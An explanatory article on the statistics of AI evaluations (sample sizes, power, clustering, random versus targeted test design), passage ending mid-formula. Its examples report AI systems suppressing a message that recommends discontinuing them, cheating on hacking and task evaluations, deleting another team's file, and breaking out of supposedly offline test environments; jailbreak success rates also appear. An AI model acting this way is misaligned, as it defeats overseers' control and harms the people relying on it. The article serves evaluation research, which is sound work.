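# Random Sampling and Targeted Coverage in AI Evaluation: Small Effects, Sample Sizes and Stratified Test Design

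## What an evaluation samples and what it is asked to find

An AI evaluation is a test in which people place an AI system in chosen situations, record what it does and score the result. Companies use evaluations to decide whether to release a model, governments to judge how dangerous a model might be, and researchers to compare models. Like pollsters, evaluators have to draw conclusions from a sample, because a system may meet far more situations than anyone can test. Statisticians have worked on this problem for about a century, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that the literature on language-model evaluations had largely ignored what other sciences know about planning and analysing experiments.

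### An email assistant

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that reads a manager's email each morning and passes on the messages that need attention. Testers want to know whether it will withhold a message it should deliver, such as a colleague's recommendation that the firm stop using the assistant. They write an inbox of twenty messages that includes this one and let the assistant work through it. The inbox is a **scenario**, a test situation that testers can run many times. Each pass through it is a **run** and yields one scored outcome, either delivery or suppression of the message.

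Testers can also alter the scenario. The assistant's instructions may state a goal ("help the firm automate its office") or leave it out. The manager may or may not review what the assistant held back, and the crucial message may be short or long. Each of these features is a **factor**, and its possible values are its **levels**. A **configuration** combines one level of every factor, such as a stated goal, no human review and a long message.

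Suppose the assistant suppresses the message in 2% of runs when it has no stated goal. This is the **base rate**, the frequency of the outcome before testers change anything. If a stated goal raises the rate to 4%, the **effect** of the goal is two percentage points. Researchers often express effects as **odds ratios** instead. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Dividing the odds with the goal (4/96) by the odds without it (2/98) gives an odds ratio of about 2. The odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of the two rates when the outcome is rare, but not when it is common. An odds ratio of 2 corresponds to a rise from 2% to about 4%, or from 50% to about 67%.

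How often customers will lose a message also depends on how often each configuration comes up in their offices. The **target distribution** is the population of situations that testers want a result to describe, such as all the mornings on which customers will use the assistant next year. If one customer in ten gives the assistant a goal, the rate over that population is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 4%, or 2.2%. A tester who ran both levels equally often would get 3%, which is a correct average for a different population. Testers can also divide the target distribution into **strata**, which are groups of situations that they sample separately, such as those in law firms, hospitals and shops.

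Ordinary question-and-answer tests contain the same ambiguity. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance across the wider population of similar questions. One model may have clearly higher benchmark accuracy than another, yet the same data may not show which has higher generalized accuracy, because a different set of questions might have favoured the other model.

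### How configurations multiply

Three factors with two levels each give the email assistant 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations, which testers could run in an afternoon. Each additional two-level factor doubles the number, so twelve factors give 2¹², or 4,096, configurations. Testing each one ten times would take 40,960 runs for one scenario and one model.

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have built a real version of the example. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models in 11 scenarios for "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that violate norms or human intentions. In one scenario, an assistant selects the workplace messages that a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the AI. Claude Opus 4.1 suppressed that message in 385 of 1,717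 runs, and Claude Opus 4.5 suppressed it in none of 326. Across all model-scenario pairs, the rate of unsanctioned behaviour ranged from 0% to 99%.

The team varied twelve factors, several of which had more than two levels, giving 7,372,800 possible configurations. Some factors gave the model a motive, such as a threat to replace it, while others, such as the date when the story is set, had no obvious bearing on its incentives. The team collected 628,653 runs, which is a very large number for the field but comes to about 2,500 for each pairing of model and scenario. Where a scenario included all twelve factors, the average pairing therefore covered at most one configuration in about 3,000. The researchers drew the level of each factor at random, independently of the others, and estimated each factor's effect from all the runs.

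### Why the same configuration gives different outcomes

Running a configuration once is also not enough to establish how the model behaves in it, because the output can vary between runs. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

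Even at temperature zero, repeated runs of a model usually differ in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to how companies serve models. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The server's load can therefore alter the computed probabilities and occasionally change which token is most likely.

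A small difference of this kind can grow in an agent, a system that uses tools over many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for an agent to resolve. They ran each set-up on all 500 issues ten times. The best and worst scores for each set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the spread. Runs on the same issue often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies, because each step depends on everything the agent has written or read so far.

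Some of the variation comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous task descriptions, tool errors, time limits and outside services among the sources of variation. Variation can even affect whether the agent finishes at all. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the configurations, each run repeatedly on a given task, finished in some runs but not in others.

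Miller warns testers against lowering the temperature to get rid of this noise. On a true-or-false test where the model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, setting the temperature to zero would make every question a certain pass or a certain failure. This would remove the variation between repeated answers but triple the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and the tester would be studying a model that behaves differently from the one people use. Miller advises repeating each question and averaging the answers instead. In the same example, endless repeats would remove two thirds of the variance in the overall score. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions and shrinks only if the tester adds more of them. Similarly, a thousand runs of one inbox would give a precise rate for that inbox but leave the others unexamined.

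### Three tasks

The testers of the email assistant might want to know any of these things:

1. How often does it suppress messages, on average, across the target distribution?
2. How much does a stated goal, or a new version of the model, change that rate?
3. Is there any situation in which it suppresses a message at least once?

People often treat an answer to one as an answer to another, though each calls for its own kind of sample.

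Leaderboards mostly report average rates. In Bjarnason and colleagues' ten rounds, the coding model Devstral-2 resolved an average of 63.5% of issues in one set-up. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, the rate is 8.0% of runs. That rate applies to other work only as far as the work resembles those 25 scenarios.

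Measuring an effect means comparing results under two conditions. Temperature itself can be the factor that varies. The coding model DeepSWE-preview resolved 31.4% of issues at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero, an eleven-point effect on capability, whereas Devstral-2 scored about the same at zero as at its usual setting. In safety, UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a plain-language account of the propensity study, reports that a stated goal, or a conflict between the AI's goal and those of the humans around it, changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. It describes this as one and a half times the rate, which is about right when the behaviour is rare, but the same odds ratio raises a base rate of 50% only to 60%.

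Järviniemi and colleagues studied changes because such changes help distinguish between explanations. A model that resists shutdown in a test may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the testers may have found a prompt that could make a model do almost anything. Removing the threat from the scenario and seeing how the rate of resistance changes is a way to start separating the two explanations.

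An evaluation that checks whether something ever occurs needs to find it only once, so its result can differ from the average rate. In 2025 GPT-5 Pro attempted the 48 very hard mathematics problems of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* twice. It solved six problems each time but eight different problems across the two attempts, which gives an average rate of 13% and an at-least-once rate of 17%. More attempts widen the gap. In another set-up, DeepSWE-preview resolved 34.4% of issues on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

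Finding dangerous behaviour can require an enormous search. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection. The company had not anticipated these incidents in its pre-release tests and found them by searching very large collections of transcripts afterwards. Such a discovery proves that the behaviour can happen but gives very little information about how often it does. A few hundred runs without an incident would not prove that the behaviour is impossible.

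This confusion is easiest to make when testers have had to work to elicit failures. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their scenarios, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared. The rates they then recorded, including the 385 suppressed messages out of 1,717, apply to the altered scenarios and do not estimate how often an office assistant hides a message.

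### How sure a result is

A rate estimated from one sample would differ slightly if estimated from another. The **standard error** measures how far sampling typically moves an estimate from the true value. A **95% confidence interval** extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If testers repeated the evaluation many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

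UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking within set rules. Every model attempted to break the rules in some runs. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each model had 475 runs, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n is the number of runs. For GPT-5.4 that is √(0.141 × 0.859 / 475), or 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 11.0% to 17.2%.

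The gap between the two models is 2.7 points, with a standard error of 2.2 that combines the uncertainty of both rates. Its interval extends from about −1.5 to +6.9 points and includes zero, so these runs do not show which model cheats more. The comparison was also unlikely to detect a gap this small. **Power** is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. If the true gap were exactly 2.7 points, two samples of 475 runs would give an interval that excludes zero only about 24% of the time, whereas researchers commonly aim for 80%.

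This calculation assumes that the 475 runs are independent draws from the situations of interest. If many of them are repeated attempts at the same few tasks, the interval is too narrow for conclusions about other tasks. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error. The interval also does not account for scoring mistakes. UK AISI used an automated monitor to detect the cheating and treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

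### Four ways to choose the runs

Random sampling draws situations either from the target distribution or uniformly from a list of configurations. Stratified sampling divides the situations into groups and sets in advance how many runs each group gets. Combinatorial testing uses a small set of configurations in which, for instance, every pair of levels appears together at least once. Targeted search puts most of the runs where testers expect failures, and often uses early results to choose later runs.

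Supporters of these designs can agree on all the arithmetic above, but they disagree about whether failures occur where testers expect them and whether results from targeted tests hold in ordinary use.

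## Why small effects need many runs

With 475 runs per model, UK AISI's cheating test had about a 24% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.7 percentage points. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken about 2,400 runs per model. Testers can calculate these numbers before they run anything, because they need only the two rates they hope to tell apart.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose testers run the email assistant n times without a stated goal and n times with one, and the true suppression rates are p1 and p2. The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard error, which for a rate measured over n runs is p(1 − p)/n. The variances of two independent estimates add up. The standard error of the difference between the measured rates is therefore

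√( [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n )

The testers will conclude that the goal matters if the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, which happens when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall short about half the time, and the power would be only 50%. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. For 80% power, then, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting p1 − p2 equal to that and solving for n gives

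n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The first term, 7.84, reflects the testers' choice to accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect that does not exist and a 20% chance of missing one that does. Raising the power to 90% would replace 0.84 with 1.28 and require about a third more runs. The bracket measures the noise in the outcomes, which is greatest when the rates are near 50%. The denominator is the square of the effect because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the runs needed.

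| Rates to tell apart | Difference | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 5 points | 680 |
| 50% and 52% | 2 points | 9,800 |
| 50% and 51% | 1 point | 39,200 |
| 2% and 4% | 2 points | 1,140 |
| 1% and 2% | 1 point | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.1 points | 23,500 |

Detecting a two-point difference takes almost nine times as many runs around 50% as it does between 2% and 4%, because common outcomes are noisier. Rare failures can still take many runs to study, because effects on them are usually small in percentage points too. For each of the three doublings in the table, testers need to see about 70 failures in total, so rarer failures require more runs. At a base rate of 0.1%, the test takes 47,000 runs across the two groups.

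The number of runs needed to detect a given odds ratio also depends on the base rate. An odds ratio of 1.5, roughly what UK AISI's propensity study found for a stated goal, takes about 380 runs per group to detect at a base rate of 50% and about 4,000 at a base rate of 2%.

### Levels that seldom come up

The formula assumes that testers split their runs equally between the two conditions. If they draw situations at random from the target distribution, the split depends on how common each condition is. Call the total number of runs N and the shares of the two levels q1 and q2. The groups then contain Nq1 and Nq2 runs. If outcomes are about equally variable in both, the variance of the comparison is proportional to

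(1/q1 + 1/q2) / N

The sum in brackets is smallest, at 4, when each level gets half the runs. With shares of 10% and 90% it is 11.1, so the comparison needs 2.8 times as many runs as an even split for the same precision. With shares of 1% and 99% it is 101, so it needs about 25 times as many as an even split.

One customer in ten gives the email assistant a goal. Testers who split their runs equally between the two conditions could detect a rise from 2% to 4% with about 2,300 runs in total. If they drew mornings at random from the customers' offices, they would need about 8,000. (The ratio is larger than 2.8 here because outcomes also vary more in the rare group. Testers who could set the shares would give that group somewhat more than half of the runs, which is the idea behind Neyman allocation.) If only one customer in a hundred stated a goal, random sampling would take about 76,000 runs.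 Almost all of them would go to the common condition, which the testers would already have measured precisely, and the error in the rare group would hardly shrink.

A small random sample may miss the rare level completely. If a level makes up 2% of the distribution, a sample of fifty has a 36% chance of containing no examples of it.

Uniform random sampling avoids this problem for factors with two levels, since each level gets about half the runs. If a factor has ten levels, each gets about a tenth of the runs, so comparing any two of them requires five times as many total runs as an even two-way split. However, testers can use the same runs for comparisons on every other factor. To answer questions about two factors at once, such as whether a goal matters more when nobody reviews the assistant's choices, testers have to divide the runs further.

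### What no failures can show

Suppose the assistant delivers the message in all 300 runs of a test. The measured failure rate is zero, and the usual formula for the standard error also gives zero, even though the true rate is still uncertain. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 runs, that is 4.9%. Zero failures in 300 runs is therefore good evidence against rates above 1%, but poor evidence against lower rates.

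In general, testers can set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. This "rule of three" gives the highest failure rate still plausible after n runs without a failure. A stricter version uses 3.7/n, which matches the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. A single failure raises the one-sided limit to about 4.7/n. Claude Opus 4.5 suppressed no messages in the 326 runs that Järviniemi and colleagues gave it in the similar scenario, but it might still do so in up to about 0.9% of runs like those.

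Whether 1% is reassuring depends on how often people use the system. If 100,000 managers relied on the assistant every morning, a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 lost messages a day. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, testers would need 300,000 runs without a failure, all drawn from mornings when customers use the product.

Testers can likewise miss successes in capability tests. A model whose true success rate is 1/n has a 37% chance of failing all n attempts. Zero successes becomes more likely than not when the rate is below about 0.7/n, and its probability reaches about 74% at 0.3/n. Suppose four generations of a model succeed at a hard task in 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of attempts. A test with 100 attempts would probably show no successes for the first two, about one for the third and about ten for the last. Someone reading the results might conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly,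 although the success rate had grown tenfold with each generation.

Researchers can get around this by making many attempts at each problem and reporting **pass-at-k**, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, calculated it for up to 10,000 attempts per problem. If a model has made n attempts at a problem and s have succeeded, the estimate is

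pass-at-k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, the average rate is 0.2% and pass-at-100 is about 18%. A test that stopped after ten attempts would have found nothing 98% of the time.

The number of attempts per problem can change how far a family of models seems able to improve. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted curves to the scores of eight small models on grade-school mathematics problems. With one attempt per problem, the curve levelled off below a perfect score however much computing power went into training, but with about a hundred attempts that ceiling disappeared. To run so many attempts, they had to cut each set of problems to a random 128, so they gained information about rare successes but lost information about the problems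 they left out.

### More questions or more repeats

Testers face that choice in any evaluation with a limited budget. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts. If a model answers n independently chosen questions K times each, the variance of its average is

[ Var(x) + E(σ²)/K ] / n

Here x is the model's long-run average score on a question, and Var(x) measures how much those averages vary between questions. E(σ²) is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. Asking each question more times reduces only the error that comes from E(σ²).

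In the earlier example with difficulty spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. Adding repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against adding more repeats once E(σ²)/K is small compared with Var(x), which here means once K is well above 2.

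That advice suits a tester who has a fixed set of questions. If adding a new question takes no more effort than repeating an old one, new questions are always better. With the same figures, one run on each of 1,000 questions gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, while ten runs on each of 100 questions give 3.2 points. Repeats make sense when each question takes a lot of work to write, such as an inbox of twenty realistic messages, or when testers care about one particular scenario for its own sake.

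On some multiple-choice tests, testers can remove the randomness of a model's answers without repeated runs. If the model answers in a single token, they can use the probability it assigns to the correct answer as the score. This does not work when the model reasons at length before answering or acts as an agent.

### Comparing models on the same questions

Comparing two models usually takes fewer questions, for the same precision, if both answer the same ones. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, and a model that happens to draw more of them will look worse than it is. If both models answer the same set, neither gets a harder draw. The tester takes the difference in scores on each question and computes the standard error of the mean difference. Compared with two separate samples of n questions each, the variance of the mean difference falls by 2Cov(xA, xB)/n, where the covariance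 measures how much the two models' scores rise and fall together across questions.

How much pairing reduces the variance of a comparison depends on how random the models' answers are. Suppose two models' average scores on each question are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. If testers can measure those averages exactly, pairing halves the variance. (Miller gives the reduction as one third, but this looks like a slip, because the unpaired variance is 1/6 and twice the covariance is 1/12, which leaves 1/12, not 1/9.) If each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, pairing removes only a sixth of the variance, because the random parts of the two models' answers are independent.

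This affects the advice that test designers take from the paper. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions and suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. The calculation assumes that the answers have no randomness. With the covariance corrected, that case takes about 730 questions. If each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, the test needs about 3,600 questions, and with ten answers per question it needs about 1,000. A test of 1,000 questions that each model answers once is too small to detect a three-point gap reliably, even with pairing.

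For the email assistant, pairing means giving the old and new versions the same inboxes. This requires no extra runs, and it would help even if inboxes that were difficult for one version were only slightly more likely to be difficult for the other.

### Questions that share material

The formulas so far treat every question as an independent draw. Many tests contain groups of related questions, or **clusters**, such as several questions about one passage. If a model misreads the passage, it may get all of them wrong. The other wrong answers then add little information beyond the first.

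Miller corrects for this by adding a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster. The term is positive when the model tends to do well or badly on both. The correction is zero if scores within clusters are unrelated, and if they are identical, each cluster counts as one observation. The correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on the reading test DROP, by 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, and by 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Dividing the number of questions by the square of this ratio shows that DROP's 9,622 questions are equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones, and MGSM's 2,500 to about 700.

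When all clusters are the same size, survey statisticians use a simpler version. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. However many runs testers add to each cluster, the effective sample size (the equivalent number of independent observations) cannot exceed the number of clusters divided by ρ.

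Messages from the same person can also form a cluster. Gray Swan reports a public competition in which 4,508 participants tried to break the safeguards of AI models. They sent 5.7 million messages, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. If the messages were independent, the standard error of that rate would be less than 0.01 percentage points. But only 1,179 participants broke any safeguards, so a different group, with more or fewer skilled attackers, could easily have produced a rate well outside that margin.

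### Small test sets and lucky results

Confidence intervals of 1.96 standard errors rely on the normal approximation, in which averages of many observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues warned in 2025 that such intervals fail on small test sets. For example, one failure in 20 runs gives a rate of 5% and an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, even though a rate can't be negative. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact probabilities of yes-or-no outcomes, extends from 0.1% to 24.9%. The problem is worse with no failures, because the normal interval shrinks to a single point at zero. If the true rate is 5%, this happens in 36% of 20-run tests, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time.

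Near 50% the approximation causes little error, but small test sets still give imprecise estimates. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that common test sets for **jailbreaks**, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, hold only 100 to 500 prompts. If 75 of 150 attempts succeed, the exact 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. By the sample-size formula, if two models each face 100 separate prompts, their success rates must differ by about 20 points around 50% for the test to have 80% power. With 500 prompts each, they must differ by about 9 points. Some researchers cut the sets further, to as few as 40 prompts, to save computing. Beyer and colleagues point out that this can mean more computing for everyone else, who must rerun the older methods on whichever prompts were kept.

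A significant result from a small test is less impressive than one from a large test, because it tends to overstate the effect more. UK AISI's comparison had a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a measured gap had to exceed 4.2 points to count as significant. If the true gap were 2.7 points, every significant result in the right direction would overstate it by more than half, and the average one would be about 5.5 points, twice the true gap. If the test had 80% power, the average overstatement would be only about an eighth.

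The bias comes from selecting results because they are significant. A tester who varies a dozen factors in a small evaluation and reports only the two that stand out will probably report effects that are too large. A second team that bases its sample size on those effects will then run too few tests to detect the real effects. Reporting all twelve estimates with their intervals avoids most of this problem.

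### Rates on a public leaderboard

Gray Swan's tracker, which the company launched in December 2026, shows how these calculations apply to current models. In one of the 25 scenarios behind its cheating rates, as Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. If every run were an independent draw, testers would need roughly these numbers to tell pairs of models apart:

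| Models | Cheating rates | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.8% and 1.1% | 16,400 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 0.8% and 8.0% | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8.0% and 18.6% | 160 |

The 120 is only a rough guide, because Astra would cheat about once in that many runs on average, and the normal approximation is poor for such small counts. Still, a test of a few hundred runs could separate the second and third pairs, but its ordering of the two OpenAI models would be little better than chance.

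The runs are not independent, however, because they share 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the test spans 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is a modest 0.1, the 25 scenarios can give at most as much information as 25/0.1 = 250 independent runs, no matter how often the testers repeat them. That is still enough to detect the larger gaps in the table, but it is far fewer than 16,400. Comparing the models scenario by scenario would recover some of the lost precision.

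A low average could also come from very different patterns of behaviour. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios might mean that a model cheats about once in 125 runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, the standard error across scenarios would be 0.8 points, as large as the rate itself, and replacing that one scenario could reduce the average to zero. A customer whose work resembled the bad scenario would face a risk 25 times the published figure.

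None of this matters if the goal is only to learn how the models behave in these 25 scenarios. The scenarios are then fixed, so only the number of repeated runs counts, and enough runs would distinguish even Astra from Sol.

### A preregistered study with 60,000 runs

Gringras (2026) planned the evaluation in *Safety Under Scaffolding* with these problems in mind. A scaffold is software that organises a model's work, for example by giving it tools or dividing a task into parts. Companies usually measure safety by putting questions directly to a model, and Gringras tested whether the scores still hold when the model runs inside three kinds of scaffold. The first let the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. The second had another copy of the model criticise the first answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into sub-questions and combined the answers.

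Gringras ran six models on 2,617 test cases, both directly and through each scaffold. This produced 62,808 records, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. The cases came from four tests, covering social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and **sycophancy**, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and main methods, putting them on public record before collecting data. This makes it harder to search the results afterwards for something significant, and readers can judge any departures from the plan because they were logged.

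The power calculation assumed 500 cases per group and a safe-answer rate of 90%, which gave the study 80% power to detect a drop of about 5.8 points in a single model on a single test. The formula above gives a similar number, 520 cases, for such a drop.

Gringras also wanted to show when a scaffold made no meaningful difference. This requires a different test, because a non-significant result may only mean that there were too few runs. To show equivalence, a researcher first chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, here two points in either direction, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post about the study, criticizes most safety evaluation papers for not separating a non-significant result from evidence of equivalence. One reason may be that showing equivalence takes so many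 cases. At a base rate of 90%, confirming it within two points takes about 3,900 separate cases per group, even if the true difference is zero. The study had to pool its six models to reach such numbers without relying on pairing.

In results pooled over all models and tests, the tool-using and critic scaffolds each lowered the rate of safe answers by 0.8 points. Both effects were statistically significant and within the two-point margin, so the study had enough data to establish that they were real but small. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1. Much of this decline seems to have occurred because the scaffold usually left out the answer options when it split multiple-choice questions into parts.

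The precise averages hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Each of these comparisons used about 500 cases per condition, not 60,000. Models gave safe answers to only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions when asked directly. At that rate, the smallest drop that an unpaired comparison with 500 cases per condition can reliably detect is about eight points, not 5.8, and it would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a five-point drop. Using the same questions in both conditions improves these odds, but even a very large study can have a small sample for any one model on any one test.

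Extra runs also don't correct measurement errors. When Gringras gave models the same items as open questions instead of multiple choice, with a different scoring method for each format, the measured safety rates changed by about 5 to 20 points. At one stage, a bug in the software that read the answers created a false gap of 48 points. With 60,000 runs, a result containing that kind of error would have a very narrow confidence interval.

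### When each run is a person

Collecting enough runs is hardest in **human uplift studies**, which measure whether access to AI helps people do something they could not otherwise do. Researchers usually assign participants at random to work with or without an AI system and compare how many succeed. Each person provides one main outcome and so counts as one run, which may last weeks and involve recruitment, training and pay.

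Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials and discussed 16 studies with them. The number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, but the median was 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. If a trial with 110 people splits them equally and half of the control group succeeds, it has 80% power only for an effect of about 25 percentage points. If 10% of the control group succeeds, AI access would have to raise the rate to about 31%. (These figures are for a yes-or-no outcome. A trial that records a graded score can do better.)

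A trial at Active Site, a biology research organisation, tested whether AI could help novices do laboratory work related to reconstructing a virus. According to one of the researchers in a post published by METR, the team recruited 153 people, gave one group access to language models and the other only to the internet, followed them for eight weeks, and spent $1.9 million in total. AI seemed to help with individual steps but had no significant effect on success across the three core tasks together. The result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk.

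How far they should have lowered them depends on what the trial could detect. Suppose that 5% of people without AI complete all the core tasks. With about 76 people in each group, the trial would have 80% power only if AI raised the rate to nearly 20%. An increase from 5% to 10% would double the number of capable novices, which might matter a great deal for biosecurity, but detecting it would take about 430 people per group. A non-significant result in such a trial is good evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a doubling.

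Researchers cannot easily make up for a small sample in an uplift study later. When a company releases a new model, testers can rerun an automated benchmark the same day, but an uplift study needs new participants. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The AI system may also change during a study without the researchers' knowledge, and Paskov and colleagues note that early and late participants then receive different treatments. Researchers also cannot simply have each person do the task once with AI and once without, because people learn from the first attempt.

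Money may be less of an obstacle than the total suggests. The post published by METR attributes most of the cost to fixed expenses and argues that people who can run such trials well are scarcer than money. It proposes large trials perhaps twice a year to check whether cheaper benchmarks still track what people can do. Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed favoured scoring the separate steps of long tasks, because a participant who completes four of five steps would otherwise count only as a failure. This gives a small trial a better chance of finding an effect on individual steps, but not necessarily on the whole task. The Active Site participants who got help with some steps, for example, still had to complete the rest.

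## The case for drawing tests at random

The formulas for error bars and sample sizes assume that testers drew their situations at random from the population they want to describe, but testers usually write or pick the situations themselves. Supporters of random sampling want evaluators to draw situations at random wherever they can, because a random sample gives a trustworthy average even when evaluators don't know where the system fails.

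Suppose customers will use the email assistant on N mornings next year, and its suppression rate on morning i is rᵢ. If testers pick one morning, with equal chances for all of them, and run it once, the probability of a suppressed message is

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

The chance that a randomly drawn run fails is the average failure rate the testers want to know. The average over many such runs is therefore **unbiased**, meaning that it would be right on average if the testers repeated the whole exercise many times. This holds whether the failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few odd offices. The testers also don't need a theory of failures to calculate the standard error. For 2,000 random mornings and a rate of 3%, it is about 0.4 percentage points, however many ways the offices differ.

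Random draws also cover factors that nobody thought to list. Suppose 12% of mornings include a message in a foreign language, and the assistant suppresses the crucial message on 10% of those mornings but only 2% of the others. The true average suppression rate is 3.0%. Testers who write only English inboxes will measure about 2%, and extra runs will make them more confident in the wrong number. In 95% of random samples of 2,000 mornings, between 10.6% and 13.4% of the mornings will include a foreign-language message, even if the testers never check the languages.

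Random assignment also helps with comparisons. If testers flip a coin each morning to decide whether the assistant gets a stated goal, the mornings with a goal and those without will include about the same share of foreign-language mornings, so language is unlikely to explain a large difference between the two groups. Random selection also leaves testers less discretion. A company that chooses its own test cases may favour the ones its model handles well, perhaps without meaning to.

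### Questions from an imagined population

Most benchmarks use questions that people wrote, collected from exams or filtered for difficulty, rather than questions drawn at random. Miller assumes that the questions came from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of similar questions. This lets a tester treat a score as evidence about a skill instead of a fact about one list of questions.

Assuming that a benchmark's questions are a random sample justifies an error bar less well than actually drawing them at random. When testers pick 2,000 mornings with a random-number generator, the error bar is justified by how they made the selection. On a benchmark, the justification is a guess about how its creators chose the questions. If they removed every question that existing models found easy, the sample represents, at best, a population of questions that would have passed the same filter.

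Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published as AI 800-3, ask evaluators to state whether they rely on this supposition. Generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions outside the test, depends on it, while benchmark accuracy does not. Miller's formula for the variance of an average score applies to generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so the variance between questions drops out and leaves only

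E(σ²) / (nK)

For 200 questions, each answered ten times, with difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 2.2 points for generalized accuracy. Many evaluators divide the standard deviation of their results by √n. According to NIST, the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

### What mixed models add

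Keller and colleagues recommend a third method, the **generalized linear mixed model**. In its simplest form, it describes the probability p that a given AI model answers a given question correctly as

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b

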